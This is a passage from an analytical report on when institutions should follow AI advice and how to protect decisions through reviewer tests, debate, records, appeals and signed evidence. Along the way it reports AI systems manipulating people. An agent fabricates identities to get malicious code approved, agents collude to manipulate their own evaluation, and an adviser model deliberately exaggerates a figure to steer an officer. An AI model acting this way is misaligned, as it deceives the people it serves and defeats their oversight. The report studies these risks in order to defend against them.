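| Hanover Institute | Disputed | No affected decision known | Legal filings and journalists' tests |
| Software project | Attempted manipulation | None; the maintainer refused | An alert about network traffic |
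| False tip and visa forms | Error | None; officials acted on none of them | Anthropic's review of its test records |
| Diella, Albania | Neither shown | None shown | A criminal inquiry into older tenders |

It would be a mistake to conclude that error is the main danger. How often each kind appears in public depends on how often it happens and on how easily someone discovers it:

manipulations per error on record = manipulations per error in fact × (chance of discovering a manipulation ÷ chance of discovering an error)

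Suppose that in one year AI systems cause 100 wrong decisions by error and another 100 by manipulation. If people discover one error in five but only one manipulation in a hundred, the public learns of 20 errors and one manipulation. The public would learn of the same numbers in a year with 100 errors and only five manipulations if people discovered one in five of both kinds, so nobody could tell from the public record alone which of the two years had occurred.

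Manipulation is probably harder to discover than error. The errors at West Midlands Police and Deloitte were easy to discover because anyone can look up a fixture or a book. If Deloitte's report had cited only genuine judgments and left out the one that counted against the system, a reader checking its references would have found nothing wrong. Successful manipulation also persuades the person who would otherwise be most likely to complain. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the project's history would show an ordinary approval with several supporters, and without AISI's records of the test, nobody could have known that one agent had written all the supporters' messages.

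Known cases also tend to come from places where somebody is already looking. An inspectorate and a parliamentary committee examined the football ban, which was argued over nationally, while most police advice about matches gets no such attention. The Hanover articles are traceable because their distributor registered, and someone who ignored the registration law would have left no filing. Even the institution itself may have no record of AI's influence. Guildford did not know that his force had used a chatbot, and few of the analysts in Anthropic's trial said that an AI system had supplied some of their arguments.

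None of this proves that hidden influence is common. If the lack of known cases is treated as a sign of successful concealment, no evidence could refute the theory. Anthropic's researchers could measure their agents' influence only because they had given different analysts agents that argued opposite sides. A city that rents one model for all its grant files has no comparison group of officials whose model argued the other side.

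## When should an institution follow an AI system's advice?

An institution can also do harm by refusing advice that is better than its own judgement. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment flattered its users but still made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. If a city rejected such a system to protect its independence, it would deny some applicants grants they deserved. Whether resisting a biased adviser helps depends on how much of its knowledge the adviser still conveys, a question economists first studied with human advisers.

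### How much a biased adviser can convey

Economists call advice "cheap talk" when it costs nothing to give and the listener cannot verify it. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an adviser who wants exactly what the decider wants can reveal everything, while advice from someone with directly opposed interests is worthless. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a better-informed adviser with somewhat different interests reports only a range in which the truth lies.

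Suppose the right budget for a programme is equally likely to be any figure between £0 and £100,000. The adviser knows the figure and wants the city to spend £5,000 more. If the city believed exact figures, he would add £5,000 to each one. The city would learn to subtract £5,000, he would start adding £10,000, and exact figures would soon be uninformative. Broad ranges can remain informative because naming a higher range would lead the city to spend more than he wants.

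With this bias, he can credibly report at most three ranges: up to £13,000, £13,000 to £47,000, and above £47,000. The city then spends the midpoint of the range he reports, which is £7,000, £30,000 or £73,000. If the right figure is £40,000, he would like the city to spend £45,000. That is closer to £30,000 than to £73,000, so he honestly reports the middle range.

The table gives the number of ranges for different biases. It also compares the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) when the city acts on the advice with the typical error when it lets the adviser choose.

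| Adviser's bias | Ranges he can credibly report | Error if the city decides | Error if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 7 | £6,000 | £1,000 |
| £5,000 | 3 | £13,000 | £5,000 |
| £10,000 | 2 | £18,000 | £10,000 |
| £25,000 | 1, so he conveys nothing | £29,000 | £25,000 |

In every row the city would do better to hand over the decision, because its suspicion destroys more information than the bias costs. The result depends on an adviser who knows the exact answer and a city that knows his bias. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof, but the theorem stands.)

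A language model with a bias from its training may be easier to correct than this adviser, since it does not raise its figures when the city starts discounting them. If it always adds £5,000, the city can subtract £5,000 to get the right budget. But the city has to know how large the bias is, and a supplier that profits from it could adjust the model in response to the correction.

Making advice checkable shifts the problem from lying to withholding. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with theories in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. In the second case, a council that knows attendance figures exist can treat their absence from a briefing as a bad sign. It can't do this for evidence it doesn't know to ask for.

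### An adviser that wants to please

A chatbot's bias may depend on who is asking. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI system that knows more than its user about some fact that matters to the user. Its objective rewards both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

When an AI system tilts its answers towards what users want to hear, the damage depends on whether they expect it. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake agreement for evidence, and their political preferences begin to distort their factual beliefs. Sophisticated users can correct for the predictable part of the flattery, but they still learn less because the system's answers depend less on the facts. If the system rates every programme an official likes "good" or "very good", for example, she can discount the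 praise but still cannot tell a mediocre programme from an excellent one.

In the model, people who start out better informed get more informative and less slanted advice. The model also shows that greater sophistication can help users interpret messages while making the messages worse, which is a reason not to rely only on sceptical staff.

Egorov and Sonin find the greatest distortion where people's hopes and beliefs diverge. The system has little reason to pander to someone who already believes what they want to believe. In *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?*, an account of the research from Northwestern University's business school, Egorov describes the risky users as people "torn between what they think is right and what they prefer to be right". In a city hall, that could be the officer who founded the grants programme and has begun to suspect that it doesn't work. Egorov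 and Sonin's model suggests that researchers can measure the problem by varying the user's stated hopes and stated beliefs independently and comparing the answers, even when they cannot change the underlying facts.

This is a theory, and the available field evidence points to a small tilt. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit by Princeton researchers in which 160 ChatGPT users put the same questions to their own accounts with the memory feature on and off, just before the American midterm elections. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that when the team repeated the audit with 167 users after the election, the tilt was 0.08 standard deviations and could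 have been due to chance. Neither audit separated what users hoped from what they believed, so the claim about torn users remains untested.

Commercial pressure may not make flattery worse. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a more agreeable chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They also compared 54 other models from eight companies and saw no clear trend towards more flattery.

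### Following always, sometimes or never

Even a small lean can matter if it falls on the wrong cases. Suppose officers working alone decide 75% of grant files correctly. An AI system is right in 85% of ordinary files but in only 30% of the files its lean affects, which make up 5% of the total. If the city always follows the system, the share of correct decisions is

0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.82

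On this count the city should follow the system and tell its officers to stop interfering. But an interested supplier or applicant would aim at the large grants, so suppose that each affected file matters ten times as much as an ordinary one. The stake-weighted score for always following falls to

(0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 10 × 0.30) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 10) = 0.66

The officers still score 75%. They outperform the system once an affected file counts slightly more than four times as much as an ordinary one.

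The city would do best to follow the system except in the affected files, but it has to find those files. The last two rows of the table show what happens when the city uses imperfect rules to send files to officers.

| Rule | Files decided correctly | Stake-weighted score | Files officers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the system | 82% | 66% | 0% |
| Officers decide alone | 75% | 75% | 100% |
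| Officers take exactly the affected files | 85% | 82% | 5% |
| Officers take 80% of affected files and 20% of the others | 82% | 77% | 23% |
| Officers take all affected files and half of the others | 80% | 78% | 53% |

Crude rules still get a better weighted score than either extreme. Sending an ordinary file to an officer unnecessarily lowers the chance of a correct decision by 10 points. Failing to send an affected file lowers it by 45 points, and that decision is ten times as important, so one miss does as much harm as 45 needless referrals. A city should therefore err on the side of referring files, as far as its officers' hours allow.

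The lean may be hard to detect. The city's records would show that the system is right more often than city staff, which encourages people to stop checking. Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, tells of a Chinese farmer whose AI adviser had been reliable on planting and fertiliser. The farmer stopped checking its advice, sprayed a herbicide it recommended, and lost much of his sesame crop. This is a single anecdote from a newspaper column, but the order of events is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

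The city can detect the problem quickly if it learns which decisions were right and sorts them by the feature that triggers the system's bias. In ten affected files, the system would get about three right, where its general record would suggest eight or nine. But someone has to think of sorting by that feature, and for many decisions the city never finds out whether they were right.

### Who can tell good advice from bad

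*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a five-month trial in Kenya that tested how well people filter advice for themselves. The 640 participants ran small businesses ranging from restaurants to poultry farms, and a random half got access to an assistant that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

Otis and colleagues did not detect an average effect on revenue or profit. Results were just over 15% better for owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand and about 8% worse for the weaker group. Both groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference came from which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. According to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the research, stronger owners tended to act on advice specific to their business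 and weaker ones on generic recommendations.

Following a generic tip such as "advertise more" costs money right away, and an owner needs to know the business to judge whether it will bring in customers. An institution that buys an AI system because it lacks expertise may be in the same position as the weaker owners. The Kenyan finding resembles Egorov and Sonin's result about better-informed users, but the mechanism differs because the Kenyan owners all received much the same advice.

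The trial used a model that suppliers have long since surpassed, and it compares subgroups of a fairly small sample. Better models may give fewer generic tips. The review also describes contrary evidence from Cao and Bhatia (2025), who found that generative AI most strongly encouraged people without managerial experience to start businesses. Both findings could hold, because starting a business is different from running one profitably.

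*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) describes a later trial that tested AI as a trainer. Students who practised with a system called Vantage scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for students who did not. The comparison included only 52 students, 16 of them in the control group, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The trial did not test whether practice makes people better at rejecting bad advice.

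### Several advisers at once

Officials can average an AI system's view with their own and with other advice, rather than simply obeying or ignoring it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, studied this with an online game in which 69 people on a university course acted as city managers. In each round they forecast a figure, such as the number of applications to a municipal grants programme, then saw advice and could revise their forecast. The researchers had fixed the advice beforehand and labelled it as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

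When participants saw only one adviser, they gave a weight of 0.65 to the city's system, or 0.55 to either the personal assistant or the human expert, in their final forecasts, and the rest to their own first forecast. These estimates are too imprecise to rank the advisers, and another way of calculating reliance gave the human expert the highest value. When participants saw both AI recommendations together, they gave 0.35 to their own forecast, 0.37 to the city's system and 0.28 to the personal assistant.

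Small obstacles changed whose advice people saw. In some rounds, participants had to type a code within seconds to see the personal assistant's figure. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% of rounds with a ten-character code. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it in these rounds.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ask how an adviser should respond if it expects a rival to influence the same person. Suppose the city's system aims to have an officer settle on 500 applications and predicts that her personal assistant will suggest 400. Her own guess is 500, she trusts it as much as she trusts each AI system, and there is an even chance that she consults the assistant. According to their formula, the city's system should recommend 531. She would then settle on 515 if she consults only that system and 477 if she consults both. If it recommended 500 instead, she would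 settle on 500 or 467. Exaggerating reduces the average squared distance from 500 by about 30%, but no single recommendation would bring her to 500 in both cases.

In the game, the researchers tried a cruder version of this strategy. If the personal assistant's figure was 100 too low, the city's system recommended a figure 100 too high, so that the average of the two was right. Participants' average error was 24.9 with this policy and 30.3 without it. The difference could be due to chance, since the margin of error ran from an improvement of 15 to a worsening of 4.5. Some error remained because people kept part of their first guess and did not weigh the two systems equally.

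The policy also required the correct answer in advance, which the researchers had but a real adviser would not. It sacrifices decision integrity for accuracy, because 531 is nobody's estimate and an officer who quotes it in a report has been deceived, even if her final forecast is close. The formula can steer forecasts toward any target, including a supplier's sales target. An institution whose staff consult outside chatbots would do better to show them both figures and explain the gap.

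### Which decisions are worth protecting

With the accuracy rates in the grants example, officers who take over a whole category of files improve the decisions only if the lean affects more than 18% of those files. Below that, they add more mistakes than they prevent. If affected files matter ten times as much as the others, the threshold falls to about 2%.

Cost is rarely the obstacle. If the lean affects half of a category and all its files matter equally, officers raise the share of correct decisions by 17.5 percentage points, so half an hour of work costing £20 pays for itself when a wrong decision costs more than about £114. Officers' time is scarcer than money, and a city should use it where it can name someone who would gain from a slanted answer, where a mistake is expensive or hard to reverse, and where nobody will later find out whether the decision was right. Large contracts usually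 meet all three conditions. Forecasting next month's applications meets none of them. The true number is known a month later, and an officer who overrides a good forecast probably makes it worse.

Decisions about an institution's purposes need a different justification, because no record of past accuracy can settle, for example, whether a council's grants exist to reduce loneliness or to keep clubs alive. An AI system may explain the consequences of each choice better than any officer could, but the council has to make the choice itself, since it will have to defend the decision to the groups that lose funding.

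## Does human approval protect a decision, and what protects it better?

Most institutions that worry about AI advice require a person to approve a system's recommendation or action before it takes effect. Some laws demand this. Human approval keeps formal authority with a person and lets an official stop a payment that makes no sense. But it protects a decision only if the official notices when a recommendation is bad, and people in experiments often don't.

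### Why approval often fails

In 2022 Ben Green, a researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee these tools. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* he concluded that people are generally unable to do the job these policies give them. He also argued that the policies themselves do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the official who checks it, and the agency and the supplier can blame that official when something goes wrong. Green wanted agencies to justify each tool and produce evidence that staff can oversee it, then win public approval before using it.

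Green wrote before officials commonly used language models that supply fluent reasons for their recommendations. Broader evidence is more mixed. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. People working with an AI system usually did better than people alone, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks. The pair tended to beat both when the person was better than the system, but adding a person tended to make results worse when the system was better. Approval therefore seems most useful when the official knows something about the case that the system doesn't.

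The five experiments with wrong AI suggestions discussed earlier also tested whether incentives make people check the advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. In some groups, participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and lost nothing by declining to answer.

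In the last experiment, with 853 people, the AI system's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, much as a drafted recommendation reaches an official. The table shows the average share of the six questions in each category. The share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting the other two columns.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
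| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

With money at stake, people who saw the AI system's answers were twice as accurate as they were without it, but they still did about half as well as people who saw none. At these rates, someone without AI lost about 4 cents over the six questions and someone with it lost about 39. Anyone who had declined every question would have lost nothing. In an earlier experiment where people could choose whether to ask the system, the prospect of losing money reduced how often they asked from 5.3 times out of six to 4.5.

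When no money was at stake, people's average confidence rose from 30 on a 100-point scale without AI to 76 with it, a larger increase than the abstract's "nearly doubled". An approver who feels that sure has little reason to read the file before approving.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI advice changes people's willingness to use their own judgement more than their ability to, since payment partly restored it. That supports making officials answer for what they approve, though a ten-cent payment is very different from having a career at stake. The system in these experiments was also nearly always wrong, while a city would buy one that is usually right. Following a good system is more reasonable, but its rare mistakes may be harder to spot because officials have not learned to expect them. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether mostly sound advice would reduce "I don't know"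 answers by as much.

### A reviewer with two hours

Even a willing and able reviewer can run out of time. Suppose a system produces 60 recommendations a day and a proper check takes 8 minutes. Checking them all would take 8 hours. A reviewer with 2 hours can properly check 15 of them or spend 2 minutes on each of the 60. The city's records will contain 60 approvals either way.

Anthropic has found a similar shortage among its own staff. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, an internal study estimated that employees in non-technical departments would need more than half a working week just to read everything their AI agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) explains that the estimate starts from the average amount of text per session. Checking that output, for example by comparing the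 figures in a contract summary with the contract, takes longer, and the employees also have other work. The study's researchers warn that a company that builds AI systems is a poor model for most employers, and a city hall will usually run far fewer agents per person.

Diario TI reports that in the same study, about 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person's next instruction. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) makes the weaker claim that this waiting accounted for 80% of the delays. Either figure bears on the pressure reviewers face, because a manager will see people holding up machines, and careful checking will look like the cause. Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex software, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. He draws on cognitive systems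 engineering, a branch of safety research that began in the 1980s. Its central idea is that automation changes people's work instead of simply reducing it. An official who used to write recommendations now has to find faults in an AI system's, which is a different skill and probably a duller job.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

A city can measure how good its reviewers are with a seeded test, in which someone plants recommendations known to be flawed among real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airports have long tested screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags.

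Suppose the city plants 40 flawed recommendations over a month among the files its reviewers read. One cites accounts that the applicant never filed, another adds a column wrongly, a third leaves out the only complaint. The reviewers catch 26, or 65%. With only 40 planted files, luck plays a large part, and the usual formula for the margin of error gives

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40) = 0.65 ± 0.15

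so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 80%. Halving the margin would take 160 planted files. If the city then tries a new procedure and its reviewers catch 32 of 40, the improvement of 15 points could still be chance, because the margin of error for the difference is about 19 points.

The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real flaws get through. If the reviewers found 13 real flaws in the same month and normally catch 65%, the files they read contained about 20, and they missed about 7. The ends of the interval give a range of 3 to 13 missed flaws. This estimate works only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the real ones.

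If the reviewer has time to read only a quarter of the files, chosen at random, and catches 65% of the flawed recommendations in those, she stops about 16% of all flawed recommendations. A city that reports only the 65% overstates its protection, because she never reads the other three quarters of the files.

Seeded tests can also overstate how well reviewers perform. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, a 2005 paper by Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, reports that people searching images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. A city that plants many flaws to get a precise estimate may therefore make its reviewers more alert than they normally are. The city should also count how many sound recommendations they reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every flaw. Someone must keep a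 list of the planted files and remove those files before any applicant gets a letter.

Planting test cases works less well for detecting a lean, because each leaning recommendation is defensible and reviewers have no error to catch. The city can instead borrow the design of Anthropic's trial and give half the reviewers a version of the file that recommends extending a grant and the other half a version that recommends ending it, with equally good reasons. If 80% approve each version, changing the recommendation from ending to extending has raised the share who favour extension from 20% to 80%, and the reviewers' approval is adding little.

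### Other ways to arrange a decision

Researchers have proposed several ways to use an official's time other than checking a finished recommendation, and have tested some much more than others.

| Measure | What changes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement first | Officials record their own view before they see the system's | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Arguments for and against | The system makes the case for each option and recommends none | Proposed; debate experiments give indirect support |
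| AI debate | Two systems argue for opposite answers before a judge | Experiments, mostly on questions with a known answer |
| Assigned opponent | A second person or system attacks the recommendation | Experiments with people; one very small AI test |
| Separate framing from choosing | Whoever writes the options does not pick one | Proposed, with some simulations |
| Record of the AI's part | The file shows what the system contributed | Proposed |
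| Appeal | Someone affected can have the decision made again | Long practice, but untested as a check on leaning systems |
| Attested evidence | An action needs signed proof from independent sources | Proposed, with a working prototype |

### Judgement first

In a judgement-first process, an official reads the file and writes down her provisional decision and the main reason for it before the software shows its recommendation. She can still change her mind, but she has to say why. The form should accept "I don't know yet", since an official forced to guess might feel obliged to defend the guess.

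In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people less likely to follow an AI system's wrong suggestions. Their 199 participants chose ingredients for meals with help from a system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, while others had to click to see it or wait for it. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with these obstacles than when they were given explanations of the advice. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than the others. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a city that surveyed its staff about such a procedure might well drop it because they disliked it, even if it worked.

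Professionals who record their own judgement before seeing an AI's may become more independent of it without becoming more accurate. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the system less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. If a system is better than officials at most files, having officials judge first could make the average decision worse.

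Already having a view is not firm protection either. In Anthropic's trial, most analysts who had voiced a preference still dropped it when the agent disagreed. Writing out their reasons might have made them harder to persuade, but nobody had asked them to do so.

Judging first also creates a record of what officers thought before the advice, which is useful however stubborn they are. Suppose that over 200 files the officers' first views favour an extension 48% of the time and their final decisions do so 70% of the time. Either the system gave them accurate information or it has a bias that they are adopting. The city can then have someone examine, without the system's help, the 44 or more files on which officers changed their minds. The comparison loses its value if the officers had already used the same system to read about the case.

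The procedure also takes time, because an official can't form her own view from the system's summary and has to read the original papers. If that takes 24 minutes per file rather than 8, a reviewer with two hours gets through 5 files instead of 15. Most institutions could have time to do this only for the decisions they have picked out as worth protecting.

A less demanding variant leaves the AI's work in view and makes people examine it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports a test in which people judged whether an AI system's plan and draft contained errors. Some got a prompt about the plan's assumptions, some a "what if" prompt, some both and some neither. People given the assumptions prompt judged more accurately than people given the "what if" prompt. No other difference between the groups was statistically significant, so neither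 prompt clearly beat having no prompt.

### Arguments on both sides

The analysts in Anthropic's trial heard a good argument for one method and none for its rival. A system could present the case for both. Tim Miller's 2023 paper *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* proposes this kind of tool, which would help people weigh the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. For the grants programme, the council would get the best case for extending it, for closing it and for halving its budget, all at the same length.

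The council would at least learn that a choice exists. But equal space can make a weak option look respectable, and a system biased toward one option can still give it the better arguments. Reading three cases also takes longer than reading one. A city could test for biased arguments by asking officials who know the subject to rate the cases without knowing which option the system recommends when asked.

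In AI debate, two systems argue for different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person decides which is right. Researchers at OpenAI proposed this in 2018, reasoning that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone may recognise it when an opponent points it out.

Julian Michael and colleagues tested the principle with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges answered hard questions about a text they had not read, relying on people who had. They were right 84% of the time when two debaters argued for opposite answers, and 74% of the time when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was correct only half the time. The single adviser resembles the agents in Anthropic's trial, which argued for a side chosen by coin flip.

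In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues ran similar tests with language models as the debaters, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker models to judge stronger ones. Debate beat a single adviser across their tasks, but it reliably beat answering without help only where the debaters had read something that the judge had not.

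Officials are often in that position, since the system has read 300 reports and they have read none. But these experiments used questions with a right answer that could be found in the text, such as "Did the swimming group report an injury?" Whether the programme should continue has no such answer. A debate about the programme may give the council better facts without helping it choose a purpose. Debaters can also win by saying more, as the models did against human champions, so an institution would need to limit the length of their arguments.

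The two sides must also be unable to cooperate. Törnberg (2026) reports in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate during a test in which OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluation. Two copies of one model arguing over a grant have much less reason to confer, but they may share blind spots even if they never communicate.

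### Someone whose job is to object

An institution can also leave the recommendation as it is and assign someone to argue against it, a long-standing practice known as devil's advocacy. Experiments give the practice some support, but in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups had more original ideas when they faced a person who truly disagreed than when they faced someone playing the part. This suggests that an official who volunteers an objection is worth more than appointed objectors.

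Fatigue doesn't affect a second AI system in this role, and the system may be most useful for choosing which files the reviewer reads. If 6 of the 60 daily recommendations in the earlier example are flawed, a second system that flags 70% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones would pick out about 4 flawed and 11 sound files. Those 15 files are as many as the reviewer can read in two hours. If she catches 65% of the flaws in the files she reads, she stops between two and three of the six flawed recommendations a day on average, compared with about one if she read 15 files at random.

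That gain depends entirely on the second system flagging what the first got wrong. If it shares the first system's mistakes, it will flag flawed files no more often than sound ones, and the reviewer will do no better than by picking files at random. Kohli's comparison of nine models showed that some shared mistakes are likely even if the second system comes from another supplier. The city can measure the gain by running its planted files through the second system too.

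Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, built a system with a separate step for challenging its provisional answer, alongside steps such as gathering evidence and checking it against the rules. A further step decides whether the case may go through automatically or must wait for a person. Seck compared the system with two common designs for AI agents on 11 appeals against refusals to authorise medical treatment. He reports that his system got 10 right and the others 6 and 5. More importantly, the others each made five or six mistakes that no person would have seen, while his system sent its mistakes to a reviewer.

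The test can't establish much because it has only eleven cases, all of which the system's designer assembled. Seck also describes two cases that his system got wrong, which would make the score nine out of eleven. And the test covers the whole design, so it doesn't isolate what the challenge step contributed.

Seck points out that an AI system may abandon a correct answer simply because it was challenged, a weakness that matters for any AI opponent. His design includes a step for judging whether a challenge exposes a real gap or only applies pressure. He cites research by Gu and colleagues on 3,600 medical cases, in which groups of AI agents suppressed a correct minority opinion in 24% to 38% of cases, depending on the dataset, and lost important evidence when they combined their views. An institution that uses an AI opponent should therefore send the objection to the official in full, before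 any system blends it into a joint summary.

### Separating the options from the choice

An official can review a recommendation perfectly and still choose from a list that somebody else has narrowed. One remedy is to have different people write the options and assess them. In the city's case, the clerk's office could draw up the lawful options from the programme's rules before any AI system sees the question. A different team, with or without software, could then assess each option, and the council would choose.

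Törnberg proposes separating functions in this way for populations of AI agents. For example, the agents that produce scientific claims shouldn't also judge them. He presents his principles as ideas to test, and it is unclear how well they apply to offices staffed by people. The closest experimental evidence comes from simulations by de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, in which this kind of separation limited the agents' influence but didn't remove it.

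The separation fails if both teams consult the same model, because their papers will then reflect one opinion. Törnberg cites a finding from the sociology of organisations that formal structures can drift away from what people do. Small councils may not have two teams to separate, but they could still require every briefing to list the options its drafters considered and dropped, with a sentence on each. A councillor who would have preferred a one-year extension could then ask why it was dropped.

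### Records of what the system did

Few analysts in Anthropic's trial stated that an AI system had supplied some of their arguments, but a rule can require officials to do so. A useful record would include the question the official typed, the model and its version, the draft it returned, the options it dropped and the changes the official made.

Seck argues that such a record must be made as the work happens, because a summary written afterwards may leave out the step that mattered. His system writes each step into a log in which every entry includes a short code computed from the entry before. If anyone alters an old entry, the codes that follow no longer match. This protects against later tampering, but a statement that was false when it was logged stays in the log.

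A record also can't show why a model favoured something, because the model's explanation may not match what it did, as Zhang and Coston found. Keeping the inputs is more useful than keeping the model's stated reasons, because an auditor can rerun the file with them.

The claim that records improve decisions rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Records probably do nothing if nobody reads them, and long ones add to the reading that reviewers already can't finish. They are mainly useful because other checks depend on them. If the file doesn't contain the conversation with the chatbot, an official can't compare first views with final ones, and a journalist can't trace a false football fixture to the chatbot.

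### Appeal

The people harmed by a wrong decision often know the most about it. A bereavement group that loses its grant because an AI summary misstated its report will notice at once, without sampling or statistics. An appeal lets the group have the decision made again.

Appeals correct wrong refusals but not wrong approvals. Suppose a biased system leads the city to wrongly refuse 100 grants and wrongly pay 100 others. If one in ten of the wrongly refused groups appeals and half of those win, the city corrects 5 of its 200 wrong decisions. Nobody appeals against receiving money, and the groups that would otherwise have received it don't know they lost anything. Small groups without a paid secretary, which a model might already undervalue, are also likely to be the slowest to appeal.

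Törnberg warns that appeals can reproduce the original bias unless they are truly independent. An officer who opens the appeal by reading the AI system's reasons for refusal starts with the same argument her colleague read. With 10 appeals instead of 200 decisions, the city has time to have her read the original papers and write down her view before she sees those reasons. The city can also use the results to check its original decisions. If sports clubs win one appeal in ten and bereavement groups win six, something is wrong with how the city reads bereavement groups' reports, including those of groups that never appealed.

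### Evidence that no one can talk their way around

Every measure described so far relies at some point on a person's judgement, which an AI system could influence. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) starts from the way institutions treat powerful people such as doctors and financial officers. Institutions require proof from someone other than the doctor before a pharmacy hands over a dangerous drug, and they seldom monitor how the doctor thinks.

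He would apply this to AI agents by taking away their power to carry out certain actions. Suppose an agent at the city wants to pay £40,000 to the football league. It submits the request to a separate program, which issues a random number for this request alone and lists the evidence it needs. The agent then asks the bank to confirm who owns the account, the charity regulator to confirm that the league has filed its accounts, and the council clerk to confirm the vote. Each returns a statement containing the request number and an expiry time, signed with a secret digital key. The program checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule that refuses the payment unless every condition holds. If they all hold, it makes the payment or gives the agent permission for that payment only, and it logs the decision.

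The agent carries the evidence but can't forge it because it doesn't have the keys. It also can't reuse last month's confirmation, because the number would be wrong. An outside system that wins over the finance officer or imitates her manager's voice gains nothing unless the rule counts her opinion as evidence.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. A signature proves that the regulator made the statement but not that the statement is true. Somebody has to decide which actions need evidence, and an agent could break a harmful plan into steps that are each legitimate. If the city required proof only for payments above £10,000, the league would get its money without proof in five payments of £8,000. The rule itself may also be bad, and the program would still enforce it. Collecting the statements takes time, which he thinks is worthwhile for serious actions but perhaps not for routine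 ones.

More seriously, this kind of confirmation protects only the last stage of a decision. A bank can confirm an account number, but no independent authority can certify that the league was the best use of the money. If a slanted briefing persuaded the council to vote for the grant, the clerk will still correctly confirm that the council approved it.

Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype but reports no trial of how many bad actions it stops or how many good ones it delays. He notes that its parts, such as digital signatures and tamper-evident logs, are well established in computer security and that other researchers proposed closely related designs in 2026. This is a reason to expect the mechanism to work as he describes, but institutions might still choose the wrong actions and rules.

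His example of a rule for releasing new software shows how much depends on that choice. The rule requires passed tests, at least two approvals and no serious security flaws. The agent that tried to get malicious code into a public project had invented several identities, and one maintainer stopped it by refusing. Those identities might have satisfied a rule that counted approvals, unless an independent service had first confirmed that each approver was a different, real person.

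## Can staff be trained, or given tools, to resist manipulation?

Signed evidence can stop a false payment, but staff still have to read briefings that argue for a grant. An institution can try to make them harder to mislead by training them beforehand or giving them software that warns them while they work.

Training can change what people know about manipulation, whether they notice it, and what they decide. Improving one does not necessarily improve the others. A programme officer may know every technique in the course handbook and still miss that a briefing leaves out the one unfavourable report. Or she may notice the omission just before the vote and let it pass. A quiz at the end of the course tests her knowledge, not the decisions that affect grant applicants.

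### Physicians who had taken the course

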